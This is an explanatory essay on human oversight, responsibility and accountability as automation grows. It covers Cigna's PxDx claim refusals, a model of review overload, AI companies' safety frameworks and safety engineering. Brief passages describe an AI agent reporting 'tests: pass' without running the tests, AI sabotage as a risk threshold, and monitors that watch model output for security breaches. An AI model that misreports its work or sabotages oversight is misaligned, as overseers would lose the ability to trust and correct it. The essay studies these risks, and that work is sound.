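# Human Oversight and Accountability as Automation Grows

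## What oversight, responsibility and accountability mean in automated systems

Human oversight of automated systems means having people monitor machines that make or carry out decisions, and giving those people the power to step in. Researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The subject has widened as insurers, hospitals and welfare offices hand more of their work to software, and some lawmakers now require oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Responsibility concerns whose duty or fault an outcome is, and accountability concerns who has to explain it, and to whom. People often use the three words interchangeably, but a dispute over American health insurance illustrates how they differ.

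### The Cigna case

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills for a test, software compares the test's code with the diagnosis code. If the pair is on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, Cigna pays. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to judge claims, who signs the refusal. According to internal records that the reporters reviewed, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

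In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed the deficiency that his own doctor suspected. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

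Cigna disputes much of this picture. In a press statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and said that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. In a fact sheet, Cigna adds that 94% of claims in the process are paid automatically and that medical directors review the mismatches. Cigna's figures and the reporters' could both be correct. If the 94% rate held in early 2022, 300,000 refusals would mean that the software processed roughly five million claims in two months. But a high payment rate doesn't show how carefully doctors review the other 6%.

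Two accounts of who reviewed the refused claims conflict, and no trial has tested them. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit that patients brought, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. They also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the list, had earlier told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

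It is easier to say who decided, at least in part, because people made some of the decisions long before any claim arrived. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. From then on, the codes on a claim largely determined whether it was paid, unless a medical director chose otherwise.

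That became a legal question because the patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the promise, holding that this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the court ruled on what the plans allow without deciding what Cigna's doctors actually did.

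### The system and what it can do

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether services were medically necessary. The label matters less if PxDx is seen as part of a socio-technical system, which consists of machines, the people who work with them, and the organisations and rules around both. At Cigna, that system includes the matching software, the list, the doctors who sign, the managers who count what they sign, the plan documents and state insurance law. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the software malfunctioned in van Terheyden's case. It compared two codes correctly, but the larger system still produced a denial of a bill that an independent doctor thought justified.

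Capability means what an automated system can do. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* takes four measures of it from the security technologist Bruce Schneier: speed, scale (how many cases or settings the system handles), scope (how many kinds of task) and sophistication (how many interacting factors it can take into account). PxDx was fast and ran at enormous scale, but it covered only some 50 procedures and did little more than look up pairs of codes. Even a system this simple can act faster than people can check it, and the essay uses PxDx to illustrate an "accountability lag", the gap between how fast automated action grows and how fast institutions can govern it.

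### Control, oversight and the loop

Regulations often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them mainly by timing and by who acts. Control aims to prevent failures through measures, taken before or during operation, that directly keep a system within bounds. For example, a fuel injector pump works too quickly for anyone to watch, so engineers build the limits in beforehand. Oversight is monitoring and reviewing a system, with the power to intervene or have it corrected. It includes auditing past decisions, hearing appeals and collecting reports of near misses, and it finds failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. The two depend on each other, since an overseer who spots a fault before it does harm still needs some control to stop it.

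At Cigna the list worked as a control and the appeals process as oversight. The medical director's signature is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar case, an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as a machine and a person overseeing it, or as one socio-technical system that includes the person. Manheim and Homewood regard this as a management decision, though it has practical effects on how the firm runs the line.

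Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw the boundary somewhat differently. They distinguish a task layer, where the work gets done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and intervene to reduce its risks. They count a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a single patient as real-time oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would put live correction closer to control. This difference is probably only one of definition. The framework is more useful for its condition that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act, and enough influence over the system to act effectively. A doctor who sees a batch of codes for a few seconds can decline to sign, but he has hardly any of the understanding he needs to know when he should. If the reviews went that way, the signature belongs in the task layer, as a step in producing a refusal.

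A common shorthand describes the person's role in an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. PxDx mixed these arrangements. Payments went out with no human in the loop, but each refusal formally had one.

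The shorthand leaves out whether the person exercises any judgement. Manheim and Homewood write that when someone's job is to approve a result a computer has already fixed, the arrangement lends "a veneer of human oversight" to an essentially automatic process. They do not dismiss humans in the loop altogether, but they want the designers of such a system to show that the person in it can do something useful. On the facts the patients alleged, the District Court took a similar view, that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the algorithm.

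Much oversight also takes place far from individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues follow the safety engineer Jens Rasmussen in describing layers of oversight that run from staff to government. Rasmussen also stressed how slowly information and corrections can travel between layers. People in each layer watch different things and can change them in different ways. The responses from outside the company in the table below come from ProPublica's May 2023 follow-up.

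| Level | What people there can watch and change | In the Cigna case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Single decisions, which they can approve, stop or correct | Medical directors signed refusals in batches |
| Manager | Workload, time, training | Monthly scorecards showed how fast each doctor cleared PxDx cases |
| Company | Whether to use a system, and for what | Executives built the list; the legal department cleared it, a former official said |
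| Regulator | Whether firms obey the rules | State insurance departments and federal labour officials promised a closer look |
| Legislature | The rules themselves | A committee of the US House of Representatives demanded internal documents |

The levels affect one another, because a manager who sets the pace of work also affects how much an operator can notice. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who had worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years when, by her account, her bosses warned her in 2020 to speed up or risk losing her job. She reviewed requests for approval before treatment, a separate process from PxDx. In one file, she noticed that a nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Finding such mistakes takes time, and Cigna was tracking how long she took.

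### Four senses of responsibility

A driver who hits a cyclist while reading her phone causes the injury, breaches a duty, deserves blame and owes compensation. The word "responsible" covers all four. Using one word does little harm here because all four apply to the same person, but automation tends to divide them among different parties.

Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome. The list, the code match and the doctor's signature all helped cause van Terheyden's refusal. Causal responsibility does not imply fault, and it can apply to software or a storm.

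Responsibility in the sense of duty exists before anything goes wrong, as when a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers. Insurance rules in many American states require a company's doctors to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In California, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse a claim on those grounds. Installing software does not transfer this duty, but it may leave the person who holds it with no realistic way to carry it out.

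Whether someone deserves blame is a question about fairness, and philosophers usually answer it by asking what the person knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently. A medical director who signed thousands of refusals without reading them might have failed in a duty and still deserve less blame than the executives who designed the process. One could also argue that a doctor knows what signing a medical judgement means, and the public record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide between these views.

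Finally, compensation can be owed without anyone being blamed. Cigna paid van Terheyden's bill after the outside review, and nobody had to be found at fault first. In the lawsuit, the District Court also separated compensation from duty. It dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue the claim that Cigna had breached its duties in handling their cases.

### Accountability as a relation

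In ordinary use, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In a 2007 article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a professional body or a superior at work. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, posting a fact sheet does not by itself make a company accountable, because it explains the company's conduct but gives readers no power to question the company or impose consequences on it.

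Accountability in this sense and any kind of responsibility can each exist without the other. A minister answers to parliament for the error of an official she has never met, and someone who deserves blame may never have to face a forum.

To establish who answered for the PxDx refusals, we therefore have to ask to whom they answered and for what. Inside Cigna, managers could use the scorecards to question doctors about their pace, but the reporting describes no comparable monthly check on whether the refusals were right. Patients could make Cigna justify a refusal by appealing, but this took persistence, and they had to know what had happened to their claims, which was not always easy to find out. The District Court accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six patients who sued, including the one the case is named after, had never had claims go through PxDx.

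Outside forums had more power. The House committee asked how many claims each medical director had refused, how often appeals succeeded, and what Cigna's own memoranda had concluded about the legality of the process. The court can go further and order Cigna to change its practice, but it is slow. The patients sued in July 2023. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, lawyers were still questioning witnesses, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

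### Two views and four questions

People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about how responsibility, chiefly in the sense of duty, should change as machines take over more of the work. Some believe it must grow with capability, so an organisation that makes a system faster, larger or more sophisticated must add enough attention, expertise and authority to match. Others believe people and institutions can divide responsibility among themselves, so that no single overseer has to keep up with the machine.

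Four questions divide the two views:

- Can people still supervise a system as it gets better?
- Does thinner oversight lead to more failures?
- Does anyone still answer when many people share responsibility?
- Can oversight itself expand, and by what means?

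## The case that responsibility must grow with capability

The argument for matching responsibility to capability has three steps. Anyone with more power to affect others owes them more care. People do not automatically gain the time, knowledge and authority to give that care when a machine gets faster or more capable. An organisation must therefore either give them more of these or limit the machine. "Responsibility" here means duty, so accepting the argument does not require a view on whom to blame when things go wrong.

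### Power and duty

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the first step its best-known defence. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* deals with nuclear war, ecological damage and genetic engineering, but he had already made the core argument in his lecture *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). Older ethics, he argued, dealt with acts whose effects stayed close to the person acting, in space and time. Nobody blamed people for the distant side effects of a well-meant act, which was reasonable because they could cause and foresee little at a distance. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, build on one another and may be irreversible. Jonas concluded that we need an ethics of "long-range responsibility, coextensive with the range of our power". In *The Concept of Responsibility* he gave the reasoning as a syllogism: technology has changed the nature and scope of human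 action, an ethics must match the powers it governs, and so we must revise our ethics.

Jonas thought this duty required people to understand the consequences of their actions, however far those consequences reach. He also thought they would fail, because we know more about how to build things than about what those things will do. He saw that ignorance as itself a reason for restraint, which he considered the next best thing to wisdom.

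Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, reads Jonas's theory as a reversal of the classic idea of responsibility, in which a ruler or the law called subjects to account. For Jonas, the powerful must justify themselves to whoever is vulnerable to them. He worried that future generations have no way to demand this, because they do not exist yet. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim is better placed because she can appeal.

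Jonas's full theory is open to serious doubt. He wanted to show that humanity ought to go on existing, but in the lecture he admitted he was stuck on where such a norm could come from. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on his work, judges his eventual proof untenable, although it defends part of the project. The argument about automation requires only the weaker claim that people who can do more harm should take more care, as we already expect lorry drivers to take more care than cyclists.

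Jonas's case for restraint is harder to transfer to automated decisions. He had in mind threats to humanity as a whole, whereas an insurer can reverse a wrongly refused claim for a $350 test. His reasoning applies most strongly to decisions that nobody can undo, or that repeat an error many times before anyone notices.

### Cheap actions and costly attention

Stanford Law School's essay on the accountability lag supplies the second step of the argument by comparing marginal costs, the cost of one more unit. An additional AI-generated decision may cost almost nothing, but holding someone accountable for it usually takes somebody's attention, because a person has to look at each disputed diagnosis or refused benefit individually, even if the organisation produced the decisions in bulk.

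A credible scientific paper used to take so much effort that its existence was some evidence of real research. AI can now fabricate the methods, data and citations. Because papers take less effort to produce, journals receive more of them, but they still depend on editors, reviewers and eventual replication to check them. In medicine, a model that helps a clinician read each scan may also lead the hospital to send her many more scans. She remains formally responsible for every reading but has less time to check each one.

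Organisations usually assign responsibility at particular decision points, such as a signature before a payment. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, may pass several such points before a person sees the result, by which time it is too late to intervene.

The essay's term for how well an institution keeps up is "accountability elasticity", the degree to which its capacity for explanation, intervention, contestation and correction grows as its systems do more. In economics, an elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes. The essay gives no formula, but the analogy suggests one:

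accountability elasticity = % growth in accountability capacity ÷ % growth in what the system does

Suppose a benefits office increases the number of decisions it makes by 300% and its reviewing staff by 50%. The elasticity of its oversight is 50/300, or about 0.17. An elasticity of 1 would mean that oversight kept pace. Below 1, each expansion adds to what the essay calls "governance debt", activity that the institution produces faster than it can meaningfully own.

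A single figure would probably hide too much, because the four capacities grow in different ways. Correcting a faulty rule fixes every later decision, however large the system is, but each appeal needs its own hearing. Cigna could have removed a test from its PxDx list with a single decision, but its doctors would have had to review the refused claims one by one.

The essay's practical test handles this better. An organisation considers which accountability mechanisms would grow if use of a system increased a hundredfold: who would review the extra decisions, who could stop the system, and who could investigate a failure and answer to the person affected. It can answer these questions one by one. The essay uses examples rather than measurements, so it makes a good case that responsibility can lag behind capability but doesn't show how large the lag usually is.

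### The responsibility vacuum

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) formally model the mismatch at a software firm where AI agents write code. For each change, continuous integration (CI) software automatically builds and tests the program. A human reviewer then approves the change before it goes live.

The model separates authority from capacity, though we normally expect a decision-maker to have both. Authority is the formal right to trigger a decision that has irreversible or binding effects, and a person can hold it without understanding the decision. Capacity is the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision does, what it is based on and how it might fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the actual code, so an expert can lose it simply by having too much to review.

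A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when:

Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and no entity has both authority over it and capacity for it. There is still a vacuum if people have only one of the two, as when a junior engineer understands a change but cannot approve it, and her manager approves it without understanding it. A vacuum can exist even when the decision is a good one, whereas a responsibility gap concerns harm for which no person seems fairly to blame.

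Whether vacuums appear depends on two rates. The generation rate, G, is the number of decisions that need approval per unit of time. Verification capacity, H, is the number that a person can properly check in that time. A firm can raise G by running more agents in parallel, but H grows at best in proportion to staff. As long as G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand everything she approves. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ (G > τH), she has less time for each decision than she needs to understand it.

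Romanchuk and Bondar believe that checking does not just get weaker at that point. They describe a "phase transition", after which it stops working as a basis for decisions and approval becomes "ritual review", a signature without understanding. They derive this under five conditions:

- Agents can generate decisions faster than any fixed human capacity can check them.
- A person must formally approve each decision.
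- Nobody has the job of owning decisions in batches.
- The organisation puts more pressure on speed than on careful checking.
- Authority attaches to individual decisions rather than to a batch or the whole system.

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a change and has six hours a day for reviewing, so H is 18. If the agents produce 54 changes a day, she can review them all only by spending 6 minutes and 40 seconds on each, a third of the time she needs. If she insists on 20 minutes, the backlog grows by 36 a day. After a five-day week, 180 changes are waiting, which is ten days' work. Two more reviewers would be enough to keep up, until the firm doubles its agents and needs six reviewers in all. Under the fourth condition, managers are unlikely to tolerate the backlog, so she speeds up.

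τ determines how far she can speed up before a vacuum opens. If she could understand a typical change in ten minutes by working at the limit of her concentration, τ would be 2 and she would reach the threshold at 36 changes a day. If 20 minutes is already the minimum, τ is 1 and she passes the threshold with the nineteenth change. At 54 changes a day, she is past the threshold in both cases.

### Why more automated checks could make it worse

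When bad code gets through, firms usually respond by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar expect this to bring on the responsibility vacuum sooner. CI can establish that code builds and passes the existing tests, but not that those tests are sufficient, that the design is sound or that the change does what anyone intended. Reading a green tick takes a second and reading the code takes 20 minutes, so a reviewer who gets more ticks but no more time will tend to rely on the ticks and read less of the code.

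They also expect H to fall. As reviewers get used to working from test results, they stop routinely opening the code and lose some of the access on which their capacity depends. In the example, if a reviewer who has become less familiar with the code needs 30 minutes per change instead of 20, H drops from 18 to 12, even with the same staff and working hours.

Some of the signals are also weaker than they look. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a short program that accepts an agent's work if its report contains the words "tests: pass", which the agent may have written without running the tests. If the change later causes a failure, an investigator starts with the reviewer, whose approval record looks the same whether or not they read the code. The reviewer relied on the CI result, which rested on the agent's report, and the software coordinating the agents had confirmed only that the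 agent declared its work complete.

This seems to be the weakest part of the model, because automated checks also save reviewers work. If a reviewer no longer has to build the program and run the tests, a 20-minute review might take 12 minutes, and H would rise to 30. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that better tools can shift the threshold, but they treat reliance on proxies as the stronger effect. Their examples are schematic rather than drawn from a particular company. Limited attention alone does not determine which effect is stronger, and only measurements of real review loads could settle the question.

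### Three objections to the model

The first objection is that nobody has measured the threshold τ. Romanchuk and Bondar reply that their argument requires only that τ exists, since for any fixed H, a high enough G will cross it. That is true, but it shows only that every team has a limit somewhere, which few people would dispute. A manager deciding whether to hire reviewers or run fewer agents needs at least a rough number to tell whether the team has passed its limit.

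Although reviewers can only check so much, the quality of their checking may decline gradually rather than collapse suddenly. A reviewer with 15 minutes per change may catch nearly everything she would catch in 20. If quality does decline gradually, a responsibility vacuum is a matter of degree, and a firm could knowingly trade some care for speed.

The model covers only decisions with irreversible or costly effects. Romanchuk and Bondar's examples are merging code into the main program, deploying it and making a payment. The model therefore doesn't assume that a person approves every decision, which would be unrealistic in many settings. Tax authorities, for example, audit a fraction of returns, and factories test samples from a batch. If only 9 of the 54 daily changes had irreversible or costly effects, an H of 18 would be more than enough. Much then depends on which changes a firm counts,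 since nearly every finished change ends in a merge, but teams can undo many merges.

Romanchuk and Bondar's model also allows for dropping individual approval. They give organisations three options: slowing generation, making someone answerable for batches or whole systems, or openly giving the machine authority and treating the results as the organisation's liability. They claim only that if a firm keeps individual signatures while its output outgrows its reviewers' capacity, those signatures will come to mean little. Cigna's refusals would fit this description closely if the reported review times are right.

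The objection about reliability is harder to answer. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious mistake. At 54 changes a day, that is more than five bad changes daily, so careful review is clearly worthwhile. If the rate falls to one in a thousand, a serious mistake occurs about every 18 working days, and a reviewer would have to read for about 333 hours to find each one. A firm could reasonably decide that the reviewer's time is better spent elsewhere.

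Romanchuk and Bondar answer that better agents fail less often but don't restore responsibility, since the reviewer still approves changes she hasn't understood. This is consistent with their definitions, which concern understanding rather than error. But they assume that someone should understand each decision even when nearly all of them are right. We don't always demand that of people we hold responsible, such as a pharmacist, who is responsible for the medicine she dispenses even though she doesn't test each tablet.

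The better defence of their view is probably that wider use can increase the number of errors even as the error rate falls. If errors become ten times rarer while use grows a hundredfold, there are ten times as many errors, and each affected person may still want an explanation. The firm also needs somebody to keep checking a sample, or it will not know that the error rate has fallen.

### Safeguards tied to capability levels

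AI companies have made the most explicit attempts to put the third step into practice. Their safety frameworks name capabilities that would make a model dangerous and set out safeguards for each. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It lists four thresholds, with one column for the company's own plans and another for what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

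| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as existing ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Standing in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | The same protections across more uses, plus advice to policymakers on early detection | The same argument, extended to well-resourced attackers |
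| Enough autonomy and access that sabotage by the AI itself is plausible | Published reports on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Logs of all critical AI development, analysed with AI, and external review of risk reports | Protection against state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive |

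Anthropic has retreated from its original commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI) recounts that the 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks safety requires. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally because, it argues, if one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) notes an April clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though this is much weaker than a commitment to do so.

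Anthropic's reasoning exposes a gap in the argument's third step. Holding a system back reduces harm when the organisation controls the whole risk, as an insurer does with its own refusals. In a race, one company's restraint may only change which company develops the system first. Jonas partly anticipated this, since he addressed his imperative to public policy rather than private conduct. But every competitor can use the same excuse, and if they all do, none of them will hold back.

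Companies do sometimes hold back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

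OpenAI also expanded its oversight. Detectors now check all text that the monitored models produce and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

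If that share stays constant, the automated part of this oversight can grow in step with the models' activity, with an elasticity of about 1. The number of people at the end of the chain can't grow the same way, and if alarms came faster than they could investigate, G would exceed H again. An overloaded team at OpenAI is supposed to stop the work, whereas an overloaded reviewer in Romanchuk and Bondar's firm approves.

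Some people in the AI industry want governments to make restraint easier. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if necessary. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

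All these frameworks need someone to judge when a model has crossed a threshold, and that judgement is getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. OpenAI likewise acted on Astra because it could not rule out the danger. Both responses follow Jonas's advice to treat ignorance as a reason for caution, although each company itself decided how much caution was enough.

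### The case against fully autonomous agents

Another approach is to limit how much control people hand over, regardless of the model's dangerous abilities. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems on five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths; at the third, it chooses which tools to use and how; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. People still determine which functions exist at these four levels. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, so people give up that control too.

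Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from products, research and news articles, sorted them under 14 values such as safety, privacy and efficiency, and considered how greater autonomy affects each value. Safety, security and privacy risks all rise. The security risks illustrate most clearly why they oppose agents at the fifth level. Below that level, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A fifth-level agent writes its own code, so it can create breaches that no developer foresaw. They also warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time, which is a reason not to relax checks as reliability improves.

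Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They recommend semi-autonomous systems that people can override. Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help us understand human intelligence, compensate for human error, or form part of a general AI that helps with problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a general AI should leave people some control.

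Their evidence is a careful classification of others' claims, not a count of harms at each level. Their finding of no clear benefit at the highest level also fits poorly with their own analysis, in which assistance to users increases at every level.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous AI systems, but the line they draw has become hard to apply. Their table puts any system that creates and runs new code at the fifth level, while their text reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that do so beyond predefined constraints. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies, and OpenAI runs model-written code in isolated environments. The industry has therefore already built what they oppose under the table's definition, but not under the text's, as long as the isolation holds.

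Staying below the fifth level would not guarantee real oversight either. The reviewer with 54 changes a day can veto any of them but has no time to find out which ones she should veto. Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is very different, because people had a single alarm to investigate and separate warning systems to check it against. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing the systems.

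## How safety engineering explains instability when oversight lags

Accident researchers described lagging oversight decades before AI agents became a common concern. Jens Rasmussen, the engineer who pictured oversight as a stack of layers, observed in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that technology in shipping, transport and manufacturing was changing much faster than companies changed their management, and that law and regulation took longer still. He noted that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to work out adequate detailed rules. Firms may have replaced their equipment by the time the rules for it are ready.

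Safety engineers treat this lag as a control problem. A system is stable if it returns to safe operation after a disturbance, and a lag can prevent that in three ways.

| Process | How it unfolds | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed correction | Errors run away, or corrections overshoot, because people respond to how things stood some time ago | Faster detection, slower growth of errors, measured corrections |
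| Drift | Small adaptations carry everyday work towards danger over months or years | Ways to see how close the danger is |
| Overload | A backlog impairs the people who are clearing it, so it grows faster | Spare capacity, or less work coming in |

People call all three "instability", but a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, hiring more reviewers shortens a backlog, but it won't help anyone notice that the work itself has become more dangerous.

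### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen explained drift with a diagram that shows an organisation's way of working as a point moving within three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

People have a lot of freedom inside the space because no instruction covers every situation, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compares these to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The variations alone would have no consistent direction, but management pushes the point away from bankruptcy and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move it towards the third edge. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while somebody keeps them up.

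A firm can usually tell when it is losing money or exhausting its staff. It is much harder to notice when work is becoming unsafe, partly because engineers protect dangerous systems with several independent defences. When somebody at a chemical plant neglects one of them, nothing visible happens. Whether it is safe to skip a check also depends on whether people in other departments have skipped theirs, and nobody doing the daily work can know that.

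Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to people in different parts of the business who were each trying to save time or money. Added equipment, overweight lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had moved it to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and they were pressing crews to leave on time. Under these conditions, one ordinary lapse was enough to cause the accident, and Rasmussen thought that if someone had prevented that lapse, another would probably have caused the accident later.

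The diagram may also explain why some obvious remedies disappoint. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to use it up, as drivers may do when their cars get better brakes. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. By his reasoning, a speed scorecard like Cigna's increases the pressure for efficiency without showing anyone how close the third edge is.

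### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

Rasmussen's diagram shows the direction of drift, but investigators also need to know where to look. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed his ideas into a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argues that many modern accidents happen even though every component works as designed.

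One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. Its programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added a catalyst and before it had turned up the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No component had failed, so better components would not have prevented the accident.

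STAMP analyses a case like this in four steps:

- Find the safety constraint, a condition that must always hold. Here, cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does.
- Map the controllers responsible for keeping to it. They form a hierarchy from the legislature through regulators, managers and operators to the software, and each level sets constraints for the one below.
- Trace the feedback that tells each controller whether the level below is keeping to them.
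- Compare each controller's model of the process, meaning its picture of how the process works and what state it is in, with the facts.

The last two steps draw on the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who held that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of it and a way to find out its current state. The software reviewer with 54 changes a day has a goal and can affect the system, but has no time to build a model of it or find out its current state.

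Anyone supervising automation needs an accurate mental model of both the machine and the process it runs, and poor feedback can make both models wrong. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes an Air Force system with a pressure relief valve and a backup. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and its indicator lights came on. The lights were wired to show only that the valve had power, and it had stayed shut. The operator thought it was open and did not use the second valve, and the system exploded.

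Feedback from people can fail too. Marais and Leveson write that when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. After the FAA withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth.

A controller's model can also be right at first and then go out of date. Leveson borrows the term "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it or control it do not. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's guidance software, and it was lost on its first flight. Designers of heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly while a doctor adjusted the device. When doctors began giving the same pacemakers to children, the safety analysis no longer fitted how the device was used.

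This makes the idea of an accountability lag more precise. An organisation can look for exactly what changed, and for the rule, manual or belief that should have changed with it.

### How many responses an overseer needs

Ashby also set a limit on what any controller can achieve, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose things can go wrong in D different ways and a supervisor has R different responses. Suppose also that no single response gives the same result for two different problems. Then, however well the supervisor chooses:

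number of possible outcomes ≥ D ÷ R

Under Ashby's principle that "only variety can destroy variety", a supervisor with three responses to 12 kinds of problem still faces at least four possible outcomes. If only one of them is acceptable, the supervisor cannot guarantee it.

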